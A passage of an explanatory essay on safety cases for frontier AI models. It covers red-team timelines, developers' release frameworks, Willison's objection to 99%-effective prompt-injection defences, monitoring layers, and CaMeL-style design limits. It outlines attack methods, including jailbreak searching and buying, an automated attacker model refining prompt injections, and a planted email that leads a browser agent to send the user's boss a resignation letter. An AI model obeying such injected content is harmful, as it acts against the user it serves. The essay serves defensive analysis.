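The safeguards remove most of the added risk in the third row and very little in the fourth. A red team that stopped after a week would rank the two cases in the wrong order, because it would have about seven answers in the third and none in the fourth. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teamers to have months if necessary, freedom to search the internet for jailbreaks, and a budget to buy them.

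The finished safety case has three main claims. The first is that the model can't add much risk except by helping novices along the route the developer studied. The second is that the risk along that route stays below the limit if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards stay in place. The second claim needs most of the evidence, including evidence that the red teamers are better at evading safeguards than the average novice. The developer pays the red teamers for success, and they hold no shares in the company.

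It also depends on the developer correcting problems within a month. To check whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. With their example values, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because people who start an attempt need time to finish it. They accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. That seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news, since it might then attract people who would never have spent weeks looking for one themselves.

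Two recent disclosures by Anthropic show that these claims need checking in practice. The first concerns whether safeguards stay in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are probably a much smaller threat than the public, but red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because the classifiers may have worked perfectly when they ran.

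The second concerns whether red teamers are as capable as attackers. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. An estimate of *E*(*r*) based on the bounties would therefore be far too high for an attacker with a similar tool. Few novices are likely to have one today, but the estimate will become less reliable as such tools spread.

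Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative. One is that the AI model affects risk only by saving time, which ignores the possibility that it makes success likelier for people with unlimited patience. They also expect the approach to work poorly for harms that take only a few requests. In the invented example, doubling the number of people who try doubles the risk in every row, and red teaming can't show which number is right. The uplift model is still useful because it makes such guesses explicit, so someone who disagrees with the developer's conclusion can point to the input they would change.

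### What developers' frameworks ask for

The leading developers base their release criteria on risk and on how difficult safeguards are to evade, not on a maximum attack success rate.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For models that could help create novel weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes, even well-resourced teams should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. A later version revised the threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

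The words "reliably" and "sustainably" matter in this criterion because a jailbreak that works once in 50 tries, or for one day before a patch, may do little for someone who needs months of help. A single-attempt attack success rate measures neither reliability nor sustainability. A safeguard test for this criterion has to follow an attacker through many requests and then check whether the method still works after the developer has responded.

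These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet them but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Its own plan is more specific and includes keeping its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. How demanding that standard is depends on how robust the first version was.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with "High" capability until the developer has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The April 2025 update added reports on safeguards to the existing reports on capabilities. The criterion is sensibly based on risk rather than ASR, but "sufficiently" is too vague for outsiders to tell in advance what result would block a release. The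 criterion may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. Under the framework, the company weighs the scale and probability of severe harm, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses, against its safeguards. OpenAI deploys the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

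A justification for deploying the page-reading assistant could state such conditions precisely. It might hold only while fewer than one page in 10,000 is hostile, staff block each new attack within a day, and the agent can't send money without approval. Staff could check each condition every week, whereas the red team's 1% won't change unless someone repeats the test.

Neither company presents the argument as complete. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

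### Whether 99% is a failing grade

Some security specialists object to releasing agents behind defences that work most of the time but not always. In *100 percent*, Willison rejects the argument that a defence against prompt injection is worthwhile if it works 99% of the time, because no security fix is ever certain. His counterexample is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as a website's search box. The standard fix, parameterised queries, sends the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database never runs it. A programmer who forgets to apply the fix somewhere can correct the mistake when a user reports it and be fully protected again. Willison argues that if the fix worked only 99% of the time, nothing that relies on such databases would be safe.

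In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison judges products that claim to catch 95% of prompt injections by the standard of web security, where "95% is very much a failing grade". Even a filter that catches 99% of attacks lets some through, and attackers will look for those.

The case for imperfect defences is partly that nobody has an equivalent of parameterised queries for a language model, which reads the user's request and the hostile page as one stream of text. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and expects that neither will ever be fully solved. If an undefended assistant obeyed every hostile page in the example, it would be compromised 3,650 times a year, and a 99% defence would reduce that to about 36. Rejecting the defence because it is imperfect would make sense only if the company could do without the assistant.

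Developers also don't rely on a single filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a combination of model training, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic's 2024 plan for handling dangerous biological knowledge had four layers: limits on who could use the model with looser safeguards, checks on requests and answers as they appeared, later review of conversations by stronger models, and preparations to respond quickly to new jailbreaks.

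A second layer helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If the company's monitoring detects half of the 36 compromises in time to cancel a payment, 18 remain. If the monitor is a model that tends to miss the same attacks as the filter, all 36 may remain. And if the agent has already forwarded a private inbox, detection doesn't recover the messages, although it may protect the next user.

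Good monitoring also takes a lot of computing power and is hard to evaluate. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic (2026) reports that its threat intelligence team disrupted malicious uses of Claude in seven areas, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. This is good evidence that the company notices some failures, but the number of cases it caught can't show what share of the total they were.

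### Patching after an attack succeeds

OpenAI's work on Atlas shows how developers try to fix weaknesses before outsiders find them. The company trained a model to write prompt injections, as it later did with GPT-Red. This model can test a draft attack in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders don't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

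In OpenAI's example, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter. After finding a new class of such attacks, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also imitate attacks it sees in real use and feed them into the same process.

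This process addresses the fifth premise, since a known attack should soon stop working. But the announcement gives no ASR from before or after the update, so it isn't evidence of how much safer Atlas became. A programmer who repairs a query vulnerable to SQL injection knows that the hole is closed, while OpenAI knows only that the new agent resists the attacks it has tried. GPT-Red found more attacks to train against the following year. Patching makes successful attacks shorter-lived and harder to replace. That may be enough for harms that a company can reverse, but it does little for the first victim of an irreversible harm.

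### Limits that don't depend on recognising an attack

A developer can get closer to Willison's standard by moving the protection from the model into ordinary software. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

CaMeL, the design that fixes an agent's plan in advance, applies this idea to individual pieces of data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels data by origin and checks each tool call against a policy before running it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to the address in a colleague's message, and an attacker has planted a different address there. The label shows that the address came from an email. If the policy allows contracts to be sent only to approved contacts, the software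 blocks the outgoing email, even if the attack has completely fooled the model. A simpler sandbox that permits email would let it through.

Even with an ASR of 60% against the model, an agent with this policy might send no contracts to strangers. The relevant test is therefore of the software and its policy, not of the model. If the policy accepts any address found in a colleague's message, the attack succeeds. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the design writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which makes them hard to check in advance and prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. The paper suggests a simpler, purpose-built language.

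These designs give up some usefulness. *Design Patterns* accepts that its agents can't perform arbitrary tasks, which is what many people want from an agent. Willison regrets that neither approach helps end users, who often connect tools that no single developer designed to work together. Still, his standard is the right one for agents that can do irreversible damage. It is reasonable to add a filter that stops 99% of attacks to a hard limit, but not to use the filter instead.

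Dangerous knowledge is different because restricting tool calls can't contain an answer once someone has read it. A developer can give access only to vetted users, or try to keep the knowledge out of the model. Clymer and colleagues note that people can get around current methods of erasing knowledge, and that leaving it out of the training data may not work well because much of it also has legitimate uses. A developer that still wants to offer a model with this knowledge to the public has to rely on imperfect filters. The case for release then depends on showing that the filters delay attackers for longer than the developer needs to notice and respond.
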